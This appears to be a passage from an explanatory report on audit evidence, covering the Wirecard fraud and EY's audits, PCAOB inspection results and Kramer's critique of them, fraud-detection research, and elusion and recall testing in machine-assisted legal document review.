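She can do better by finding out why the real sales broke the rule. Perhaps 8,000 of them were orders the company shipped in two parts. If she rewrites the rule so the software adds up the parts before matching, those exceptions disappear. The false sales stay on the list because they have no second shipment. About 8 percent of the remaining 2,180 exceptions are false, and a sample of 60 now has a 99 percent chance of including one.

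Dismissing every exception that looks like a part shipment could remove false sales along with the honest ones. It would be quicker, but it is the same mistake as calling an error in a sample an anomaly. Even the better method would not catch the 20 false sales that the software never flagged.

### New rules for data analysis

In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence and on responses to risk to address technology-assisted analysis. It warned in its Federal Register notice (2024) that badly designed analysis might not give auditors sufficient evidence. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024), the amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin after 15 December 2025, so the first year covered for companies with calendar financial years is 2026.

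The SEC, which approved the amendments, says they clarify what counts as a test of details and set out the auditor's duties when such a test identifies items that need further investigation. An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes must achieve each of them. For example, a program that lists unusual sales may help her decide where the risks are, but it counts as a test of those sales only if it gives her evidence of whether they were recorded correctly. The SEC's order in the Federal Register also mentions controls over information technology and the need for sufficiently detailed data, which the three office buildings illustrate.

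Commenters generally supported the PCAOB's aim. According to the SEC's *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*, analytical tools could free auditors from outdated and needlessly slow work and help the profession attract young people. In its *Comment Letter to the SEC re Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* (2024), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, objected to one paragraph, which revised the auditor's duty to evaluate outside information received through the company. The PCAOB has issued a policy statement on how to implement that paragraph.

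The duty probably adds work, since a company may hold many electronic orders and bank records from outside parties. But it addresses a serious weakness of whole-population testing. If the company can edit a customer's order before passing it on, a perfect match between the order and the ledger proves little.

Many countries outside the United States use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revising three of them, on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. The proposals would redefine audit evidence for digital records, strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, and clarify the role of analytical procedures alongside other tests. The board is taking comments until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*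 includes a separate survey for investors and lenders.

The IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, reasoning that principles hold up better when technology changes quickly. A rule written for one kind of software could be obsolete within a few years. But principles leave a lot to the judgement of auditors who may be under pressure to accept less evidence. Andersen understood that it should examine head-office entries and asked for them, then carried on without them. A rule that auditors must obtain the complete file of journal entries, or report the refusal to the audit committee, would apply to any software and would have made it harder for Andersen to continue without the entries.

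The IAASB's announcement gives no figures on whether these tools help auditors find more misstatements. The WorldCom case is encouraging because two people found billions of dollars of false entries soon after they could search the ledger, but those entries were enormous, round and undocumented. At HealthSouth, the compliance director also found suspicious entries by searching the accounting system, yet the fraud continued for more than three years afterward. A fairer test would be to give audit teams identical ledgers with planted misstatements of many sizes, let only some teams use the software, and count the misstatements each team found.

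## Wirecard and reliance on what management supplies

Auditors depend partly on what managers tell them, because only managers know some of the facts and many of the documents pass through their offices. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after reporting €1.9 billion of cash that it could not produce. For years the evidence for such balances had come from the company and from partners it had chosen.

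### What a signed statement is for

A written representation is a signed statement in which management confirms facts to the auditor, usually in a letter at the end of the audit. It can also record what management intends. Suppose a company paid €10 million for a bond that is now worth €8 million. Under US rules it can generally keep the bond at cost if it intends to hold it until the borrower repays, but it must recognise the €2 million loss if it intends to sell. The auditor can check whether the company has sold similar bonds early and whether it can afford to wait. No document proves what managers intend, so she also asks them to state it in writing.

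The letter also confirms what managers have told the auditor during her work. According to the PCAOB, this documents that their statements still hold and reduces the risk of misunderstanding. Managers also accept responsibility for the accounts and confirm that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. A finance director who said in a meeting that the company had no other debts can't easily claim, after signing the letter, that the auditor misheard him.

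ISA 580 is the international standard on written representations. Its Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), says these representations are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they deal with. Under the FRC's British version, even a reliable representation does not reduce the other evidence the auditor needs. This is sensible because a manager who has falsified the accounts will probably sign false representations too.

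If managers refuse to sign, the auditor must discuss the refusal with them and reconsider their integrity and anything else they have told her. If they won't confirm that they have met their own responsibilities, or she concludes that their confirmation is unreliable, she must disclaim an opinion. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* explains that other evidence alone cannot establish whether they have met those responsibilities, and that the possible effects are not confined to particular accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2805* treats a refusal as a limit on the audit that rules out a clean opinion.

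A false representation also casts doubt on the others. If managers confirm that the company has no mortgage on its warehouse and the land register shows one, the auditor must investigate, and she has less reason to believe what they told her about the bond.

### How auditors rank evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives general principles for judging evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that reaches her through someone else. Original documents are better than copies, and internal records are more reliable when the company's controls over them work. For a bank balance, these principles suggest roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest:

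| Evidence | Why it is better than the one before | How it can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's oral statement | | He can lie or misremember |
| A signed representation | He is accountable for a definite statement | He can sign a lie |
| The company's ledger | Staff record entries routinely, under controls | Managers can override the controls |
| A bank statement supplied by the company | The bank created it | The company can alter it |
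| A reply sent by the bank to the auditor | The company does not handle it | The address can be false, or someone at the bank can collude |

The altered invoice at HealthSouth belongs in the fourth row. The last row describes a confirmation, which is strong evidence only if the auditor has established who is replying and whether that person knows the answer.

### The money in the trustee accounts

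Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. It claimed that in parts of Asia, three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed payments for merchants it had referred to them. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) describes how the money was supposed to move. Wirecard recorded the merchants' fees as revenue, and the partners kept a commission and owed Wirecard the rest. Wirecard also promised to cover the partners' losses, such as those from reversed payments, and secured this promise with cash held by a trustee.

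This gave Wirecard a commercial explanation for why most of the profit never reached its own bank accounts. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG found about €1 billion of recorded payments from the partners into trustee accounts. It could trace only €85 million, or 8 percent of the total, into accounts at Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary. An April 2019 *Financial Times* article quoted by KPMG put the three partners' contribution at 95 percent of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

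EY (formerly Ernst & Young) approved Wirecard's accounts for 2014 to 2018. The trustee's confirmations supported the balances for 2016 to 2018. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that in those years EY had not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

Wirecard had chosen the trustee, and KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability. This weakens the trustee's confirmation, which looks like the strongest evidence in the table because the trustee is a separate firm. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins had made a similar mistake when they accepted confirmations of stock from suppliers they knew only through the company.

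### What KPMG asked for

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019, after the press had accused the company of inventing revenue. KPMG's forensic investigation was not an audit of the accounts, and it set a higher standard of evidence. It tried to follow the payments back to the merchants and forward to the bank:

| What KPMG wanted to establish | What it received for 2016–2018 | What was missing |
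|---|---|---|
| That the customers existed | Contracts between Wirecard and the partners | Contracts between the partners and the merchants |
| That the payments took place | The partners' statements and screenshots of totals | Data on transactions and their settlement |
| That the cash existed | Confirmations from the trustee | Bank statements and confirmations from the bank |

The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and, according to the company, no longer answered its inquiries. Almost all the documents KPMG received were electronic copies that it could not authenticate, and some arrived months late. Wirecard had said that it kept no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY supplied minutes for both years on 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG finished its report. There may have been an innocent explanation, but an investigator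 would want to know when those minutes were written.

Wirecard's management board signed a representation letter about the trustee accounts on 4 March 2020. KPMG asked for a final letter covering its investigation but never received one. KPMG concluded that it could neither confirm nor rule out that the revenue existed.

Wirecard announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. A few days later, Wirecard (2020) argued that contracts, accounts and confirmations had proved the revenue to the standard of an annual audit, even if a forensic investigation required more. But KPMG had not found evidence that the business was real either. Wirecard treated the lack of proof of fraud as support for its accounts, although the documents that could have proved or disproved them were missing.

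### The banks' replies

By the end of 2019 a new trustee supposedly held the money at two banks in the Philippines. EY received apparent confirmations from both banks, dated 16 and 17 March 2020. KPMG would not rely on them until it had direct replies from the neutral offices that handled such inquiries at each bank. The pandemic had delayed those replies.

In June the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of cash. It filed for insolvency a week later, and EY refused to certify the 2019 accounts. Recent German press reports often put the missing amount at €1.7 billion. According to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026), the insolvency administrator has found no trace of the money.

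### EY's defence and the inquiry

EY said in June 2020 that it had been the target of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even extended audit procedures may fail to uncover such collusion. It added that the false confirmations had come to light during its own audit of the 2019 accounts. The claim of forgery is well supported. Finanzen.at reports that the judges at the later criminal trial of Wirecard's managers presented numerous documents that prove the fraud, including sham contracts and forged account balances.

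A committee of inquiry set up by the German parliament, the Bundestag, appointed four special investigators to examine EY's audit files and help it judge whether auditors could have discovered the fraud earlier. In Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), the investigators applied the principle "Not documented, not done", so they gave EY no credit for work missing from its files. They investigated for only a month, concentrated on the audits for 2014 to 2016, and could not rule out that other documents would have changed their findings.

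The investigators found that EY had studied the third-party business intensively, so the failure is hard to attribute simply to ignorance of how Wirecard claimed to make money. According to press accounts of their report, EY had missed warning signs of fraud and relied on executives' verbal assurances on important questions.

EY had also received specific allegations from a whistleblower in 2016, and its forensic specialists then began an investigation called Project Ring. According to slides by KPMG (2019) in the inquiry's files, EY confirmed in a letter on 10 April 2018 that it had stopped the work. The allegations gave EY a reason to demand stronger evidence, whether or not they were proven.

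The Bundestag's inquiry therefore partly answers EY's defence. A forged confirmation can deceive a careful auditor, but EY had reasons to doubt the company and could have asked the bank directly. The account was supposedly in the trustee's name, so the bank might have refused to reply without the trustee's permission. If so, EY could have asked the trustee to authorise a reply and treated a refusal as a serious gap in the evidence.

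In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies.

### Where the cases stand

Investors have turned to EY partly because they can expect little from Wirecard. About 50,000 shareholders claimed damages from the insolvent company, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held on 13 November 2025 that their claims do not rank as ordinary insolvency claims, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). In December 2025 the court ordered EY to give the insolvency administrator information and access to its files, heise's *Wirecard scandal* reports.

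Investors also failed to keep EY in a model case, a procedure for deciding questions common to many lawsuits. The Bayerisches Oberstes Landesgericht (2025), a Bavarian appeals court, excluded the claims against EY because Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts with the audit opinions. The agency report *Wirecard-Skandal* stated in October 2026 that the Federal Court of Justice had upheld this decision.

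The ruling concerned procedure and did not clear EY. Investors can still sue separately. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach Rechtsanwälte's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by the lawyers for the lead claimant, says the court indicated that EY is liable only for intentional harm contrary to public policy. The lawyers believe they can meet this test and hope to finish the cases in 2027. An auditor could fall well short of professional standards without intending harm, so the regulator's finding does not settle the investors' claims.

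The criminal trial of Markus Braun, the former chief executive, and two other managers began in Munich in December 2022. In September 2026 the presiding judge said there was no indication that the third-party business had existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. Braun and the former chief accountant deny taking part. As of 3 December 2026, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* warns of possible delays.

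Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, says that Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020, deceived him and diverted real profits with accomplices. Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess* explains that Braun's defence also relies on the failure of outside checks, including audits by EY, whose auditors noticed nothing. EY says that management deceived it.

### More documents from the same source

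KPMG's work also shows how little a larger sample can achieve. KPMG compared the partners' statements with their contracts and could verify, at least in part, about three quarters of the revenue for 2016 to 2018. The deviations it found in revenue and costs came to a net €14 million, and correcting them would have raised Wirecard's income. This result might have reassured an auditor who checked only the arithmetic. The comparison tested whether the statements followed the contracts, but it could not show whether any merchant had made a payment.

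KPMG received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Its unfinished analysis had found no material difference between these records and Wirecard's accounts. Even a complete match would have proved little if the same people had invented both the records and the accounts.

Counting documents can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a balance is fictitious. She assumes that a real balance always comes with a confirmation and that a fictitious one has a 20 percent chance of coming with one. After she receives a confirmation, the chance that the balance is fictitious is

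(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2 percent

If she receives four more documents and treats each as independent evidence of the same strength, the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000. But if whoever forged the first document would also have forged the other four, the chance is still 2.2 percent. And if a forger could always have produced the first document, the chance never fell below 10 percent.

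Evidence the auditee does not control is therefore more useful to the auditor than a larger sample. The same is true for a reviewer who has only AI agents' reports on their own work.

### The new rule on confirmations

The PCAOB has since strengthened its rules on confirmations for audits in the United States. Its revised *AS 2310* applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, according to the PCAOB's current collection of standards. The old standard presumed that auditors would ask customers to confirm what they owed, but had no equivalent requirement for cash. The new one requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to obtain the evidence by directly accessing records kept by a knowledgeable outside source.

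The auditor must also keep control of the process by choosing the items, sending the requests and receiving the replies herself. She can no longer rely only on negative confirmations, which ask the recipient to reply only if he disagrees. A missing reply may mean that the balance is right or that nobody opened the letter.

These rules would have made it harder for an auditor to accept screenshots from the auditee as evidence of cash. They might not have prevented the mistake at Wirecard on their own, because an auditor might have treated the trustee as the knowledgeable third party. She would still have had to ask whether the trustee was independent and whether the bank could confirm the balance. Even a letter with a bank's name on it would not have been enough, as the papers of March 2020 showed. She would have had to find the bank's address herself and write to the office responsible for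 confirming balances.

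## How often audits find what is wrong

The frauds at HealthSouth, WorldCom and Wirecard can't show how often audits fail, because they are famous for how much the auditors missed. In the United States, the most regular evidence comes from the PCAOB, which re-examines a selection of audits every year and reports those in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for the audit opinion. The share of inspected audits with this problem at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2025. The firms say their work has improved, but a former PCAOB lawyer suspects that oversight has weakened.

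### What a deficiency means

The PCAOB lists its most serious findings in Part I.A of its report on each firm. These findings concern the evidence for the auditor's opinion on the accounts, on the company's internal controls, or on both. For example, the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a consumer goods company in which Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of its revenue. Deloitte's sample for testing revenue in one business unit was also too small.

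The prices may still have been right, but inspectors usually can't tell, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures and have no direct access to its managers or books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) covers 312 audits by the six largest US firms that were inspected in 2025. Of these, 39 had Part I.A deficiencies, and only one led to a restatement. The Center presents the low number of restatements as context for the deficiency rates. But it is weak evidence that the accounts were right, since inspectors without access to the books would struggle to find a misstatement that the auditor had missed.

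A clean inspection doesn't show that the accounts are right either. Inspectors review only part of each audit, and a file may look complete even if it contains a well-forged bank confirmation.

### Better audits or weaker oversight

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the results for each firm, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026:

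| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Combined | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

EY attributed its result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. But the investment runs through 2027, and the audits inspected in 2025 generally covered financial years ending in 2024, so only part of the money could have affected them. Deloitte credited an approach that combines AI with its staff's judgement. Neither firm gave a comparison of audits done with and without the new tools to support its explanation.

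In September 2026 George Kramer, who had worked in the PCAOB's general counsel's office for 12 years, questioned the Big Four's inspection results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Canadian Accountant puts the cuts at 9 percent of the budget and about 5 percent of the staff. Kramer extended the trend from earlier years and got a rate of 14 to 17 percent for 2025, about twice the published figure.

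Kramer also found the dates of the reports odd, because all four had carried the same date a year earlier. This time the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer thought the most likely explanation was that the board had removed some findings at the firms' request. He asked whether officials who had once worked for EY had stayed out of any decision about its report. He acknowledged that he was speculating about a confidential process, but he found it even harder to believe that quality had improved so sharply at all four firms at once.

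The dates are weak evidence, because Deloitte's report was among the first and shows the same 5 percent as EY's. The fall was also visible before the new board members arrived in February 2026. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair said he was certain the largest firms' rates would fall again (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). In December, EY predicted a rate below 10 percent in *A message from our leadership*. Neither statement rules out leniency during the inspections, but both make it less likely that the new board produced most of the fall by removing findings at the end.

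Kramer's trend line also starts in 2022, when the rate was unusually high. The Big Four's combined rate was 12 percent in 2020, according to Ho, so 8 percent is a record low for recent years but not far below what the firms had achieved before. The rate had already fallen to 20 percent in 2024 under Erica Williams. During her three and a half years as chair, the PCAOB imposed 76 percent of all the penalties it had ever imposed in auditing cases, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

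Results for other firms complicate both explanations. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the rate fell from 52 to 18 percent at the annually inspected US firms outside the global networks. Those firms probably had neither a billion dollars to invest nor much political influence. At foreign members of the global networks, which the PCAOB also inspected, the rate rose from 24 to 26 percent. Regulators elsewhere also reported slightly more findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. These figures would fit either a general improvement in American audits or a general softening in how the PCAOB inspects American firms.

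The improvement is probably partly real, since it began under a demanding board. It is unknown how much of the 2025 fall reflects real improvement, and in October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman said the board was still trying to identify the causes.

### Could EY's result be luck?

Kramer put the odds that random variation explained EY's fall from 18 deficient audits to 3 at 1 in 6,000. Claude, an AI model, did the calculation and Kramer checked it, but the article doesn't show the working. A standard comparison of two proportions comes close to his answer. Over the two years, 21 of 128 audits were deficient, or 16.4 percent. If that was the true rate in both years, the difference between two random samples of 64 would have a standard error of

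√(0.164 × 0.836 × (1/64 + 1/64)) = 6.5 percentage points

The actual fall was 23.4 points, or about 3.6 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a fall at least that large would happen about once in 5,800 tries. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 1 in 3,600. EY had the largest fall of four firms, and at least one of four firms is more likely to show a striking change than a single firm chosen in advance. Multiplying the Fisher probability by four to allow for this gives about 1 in 900. These figures are not the probability that luck explains the fall, but luck is still a poor explanation.

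The calculation is for a random sample, but most of the inspected audits weren't chosen at random. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits by risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. The PCAOB warns that the selection doesn't represent all of a firm's audits and that results may not be comparable from year to year. If inspectors had picked easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in EY's work.

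The PCAOB's figures give some evidence against this. It chose the same number of audits by each method in both years. Inspectors reviewed revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found deficiencies in nine. In 2025 they reviewed it in 42 and found deficiencies in one. So inspectors didn't simply move to different parts of the accounts, though they could still have picked easier clients or judged similar work less strictly.

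The test also assumes that each audit fails independently of the others. If EY's standard instructions contained a flaw, dozens of teams might repeat it, and one correction could remove many deficiencies. That would be a real improvement, but narrower than the fall in deficiencies suggests.

The 12 random selections avoid the bias of inspectors choosing audits by risk, and none had a Part I.A deficiency in 2025. But if 22 percent of EY's audits were deficient, 12 random selections would still include no deficient audits about 5 percent of the time (0.78^12), so the result is consistent with almost any rate up to 22 percent. With 60 random selections and no deficiencies, that upper limit would be about 5 percent.

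More random inspections would leave fewer for the riskiest audits, but the PCAOB needs some random inspections because it also uses inspection results to track quality over time. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. It would also give firms some influence over which audits are inspected, making an independent random sample more important.

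Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings and compare them with the published ones. This would show whether anyone had removed findings from the draft, but not whether inspectors had written fewer in the first place. To test that, a separate team could re-inspect a random set of files from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the original results.

### How much fraud stays hidden

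Inspections measure whether auditors did enough work. Researchers also study who detected known frauds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. External audits first detected 3 percent of the 1,921 cases in its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, while tips uncovered 43 percent.

The 3 percent figure makes auditors look worse than they are. Most cases were thefts by employees, and only about 5 percent involved falsified accounts. The median loss was $145,000. An auditor of the company with $20 million of income, where overall materiality is $1 million, would not design her tests to find a loss that small. The survey also relies on members who chose to respond, and it leaves out fraud that nobody found.

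In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at big American companies and credited auditors with about a tenth of the detections. Employees, journalists and industry regulators together found many more.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) estimates how many frauds go undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, and after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors and regulators had reason to look at them closely. Frauds already under way at these companies were therefore more likely to be discovered than similar frauds elsewhere.

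Suppose that in the following months investigators expose fraud at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients and at 1 percent of comparable companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients, then the true rate was 3 percent everywhere. Ordinary scrutiny found a third of it:

share normally detected = 1% / 3% = 33%

The economists' estimate from the real data was also about one third. They used it to calculate that around 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

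The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds. If it found 80 percent of them in the example, the true fraud rate was 3.75 percent and ordinary scrutiny found 27 percent of frauds. The economists therefore describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound.

That description holds only if Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they were one and a half times as likely, the true rate elsewhere in the example would be 2 percent, and ordinary scrutiny would have found half of the fraud. In 2004, Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found that Andersen's clients had not restated their accounts significantly more often than other firms' clients. This supports the assumption, but restatements reflect only errors that somebody found. Suspicion of Andersen could also have led people to accuse its clients on weaker evidence, which would make hidden fraud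 look more common than it is.

The one-third estimate includes frauds detected by anyone, so it isn't the auditors' success rate. It does suggest that most frauds go undetected, and that counting only those that surface after clean opinions understates how many audits missed a fraud.

### Corrections and deterrence

Counts of detected fraud leave out the errors that auditors fix. If an auditor finds $2 million of invented sales in a draft and management removes them, the published accounts are correct and no scandal follows. William Kinney and Roger Martin reviewed nine studies of such corrections in *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial Reporting?* (1994). The corrections mostly lowered reported earnings and assets, as one would expect if managers tend to be optimistic and auditors challenge them.

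The number of corrections auditors propose doesn't show what fraction of the errors they found. An auditor who proposes ten corrections may have caught nearly every error, or only a small share of the errors in a very bad set of books.

Deterrence is harder to measure because it requires knowing what people would have done without an audit. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) measured it in an experiment with road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Olken told officials in a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 percent. Engineers then took samples from the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. The gap between reported and estimated spending was about 8 percentage points smaller in the villages told to expect an audit.

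The audits did not eliminate the missing spending. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some apparently switched to a form of favouritism that the audit was less likely to punish. Auditing village roads is also very different from auditing a listed company, whose managers know that auditors come every year. But the experiment shows that an audit can prevent misreporting without detecting any, and it supports the inspection game's prediction that the chance of detection affects behaviour.

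### Which misstatements get through

There are few counts of why auditors miss misstatements, because an undetected misstatement leaves no record of the reason. The PCAOB's reports do list the auditing standards a firm broke. In the reports on EY and Deloitte for 2023 to 2025, the Part I.A findings cite standards 247 times. More than half of these citations (133) concern the audit of internal controls, 13 concern sampling, 12 concern estimates, and only one is to the standard on fraud.

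This doesn't mean that fraud is rare or that auditors handle it well. A single audit can produce many citations, and inspectors can cite only failures that are visible in the auditor's file. Some causes of missed misstatements are much easier to see there than others:

| Cause | Example | What an inspector could see in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | HealthSouth's insurance adjustments | Whether the auditor tested the assumptions |
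| Omission | An unrecorded debt to a supplier | Whether she searched outside the ledger |
| Forged evidence | HealthSouth's altered invoice | An apparently genuine document, unless it has visible flaws |
| Collusion | McKesson & Robbins's fictitious suppliers | Replies that appear to come from independent parties |

The deficiency rate is therefore most informative about work that auditors skipped or did badly. It could fall to zero even if forgery and collusion stayed just as common. An inspector might still notice that the auditor relied on copies or never checked who sent a reply.

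## Testing what a machine discarded in document review

Auditors have trouble finding omissions because a sample of ledger entries can't include an item that someone left out. Lawyers who sort documents by machine can find omissions more easily because they can sample the rejected documents, which stay on file. American courts have supervised such tests since 2012.

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to its requests, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to find them. Its lawyers can use a classifier, software that sorts documents into relevant and irrelevant, and hand over those it marks relevant, except for confidential legal advice. The opponent usually never sees the rest, so it wants to know the search's recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. The lawyers can estimate recall from the elusion,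 the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

### How a court came to accept machine review

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), five women accused an advertising group and its public relations firm, MSL, of discriminating against female staff. MSL had about three million emails to search. At its estimate of $5 a document, reading them all would have cost $15 million. MSL proposed to let software rank the emails and to review and hand over only the top 40,000, which would cost $200,000. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails ranked lower.

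Peck approved a plan without a fixed cut-off. Senior lawyers would train the software by labeling a random sample of 2,399 emails and others they found by keyword. They would check its results in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, then read a random sample of 2,399 emails it had rejected. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document read in these steps, including the irrelevant ones, except those that were legally privileged.

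A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate any percentage of a collection of three million to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 2,401, and a small correction for the size of the collection reduces this to 2,399.

Peck's decision was easier because the two sides had already agreed that MSL could use the software and disagreed only about how. He also thought the alternatives were worse. He cited a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced searchers used keywords and other techniques on 40,000 documents about a train accident. The searchers believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found 20 percent on average.

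The plaintiffs objected that MSL had not said how many relevant emails could turn up in the final sample before the search counted as a failure. Peck considered the objection premature because he did not yet know what the search would find or cost. But an auditor sets her tolerable misstatement before she draws a sample, partly so that she can't adjust it to suit the result, and the plaintiffs had reason to want the limit set in advance too. A district judge upheld Peck's ruling in April 2012, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software For Assessing Relevancy* (2012).

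### From elusion to recall

Suppose the machine finds 16,000 relevant documents, which lawyers have checked, and discards 1,000,000. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 discards and finds that 6 are relevant. Then

elusion = 6 / 1,500 = 0.4%

missed documents = 0.4% × 1,000,000 = 4,000

recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 4,000) = 80%

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six documents. Under a Poisson distribution, she would find six or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time if the expected number were 13.1, and six or more only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 2.2. Scaled up to the whole pile, these limits correspond to about 8,700 and 1,500 missed documents, so the 95 percent interval for recall runs from 65 to 92 percent.

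If she read 15,000 discards and found 60 relevant ones, the interval would narrow to between 76 and 84 percent. At $5 a document, the larger sample would cost $75,000 instead of $7,500. She could sometimes get a similar gain more cheaply by using the machine's scores in the estimate.

A low elusion rate sounds reassuring, but it can accompany poor recall when relevant documents are rare. In each of these cases the machine discards a million documents with an elusion of 0.4 percent:

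| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 96,000 | 4,000 | 96% |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

Parties still agree on limits for elusion alone. In *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, a July 2026 protocol for AI review sets an expectation that elusion won't exceed 3 percent, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the example, that limit would allow 30,000 missed documents and a recall of 35 percent. If only 2 percent of a collection were relevant, software that discarded everything would meet the limit with a recall of zero.

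*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that in a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, between 0.3 and 1.5 percent were relevant, depending on the topic.

Elusion is popular because a moderate sample measures it precisely. In a sample of 2,400 discards with a true rate of 3 percent, the margin of error is about 0.7 points. Recall is harder to estimate, but it is what the opponent needs to know. The parties in the 2024 case *Tremblay v. OpenAI* argued over which measure to use, according to the law firm Sidley. A sensible protocol would require both figures and the counts behind them.

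### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case about chicken prices, requires an estimate of recall. It also tests the work of human reviewers, who may wrongly reject documents that the software sent them. In this example the sample sizes come from the order and the other numbers are invented:

| Group | Size | Sample | Relevant in sample | Projected relevant |
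|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by the review | 20,000 | 500 | 400 | 16,000 |
| Rejected by a human reviewer | 30,000 | 500 | 10 | 600 |
| Excluded by software, never read | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 4,000 |

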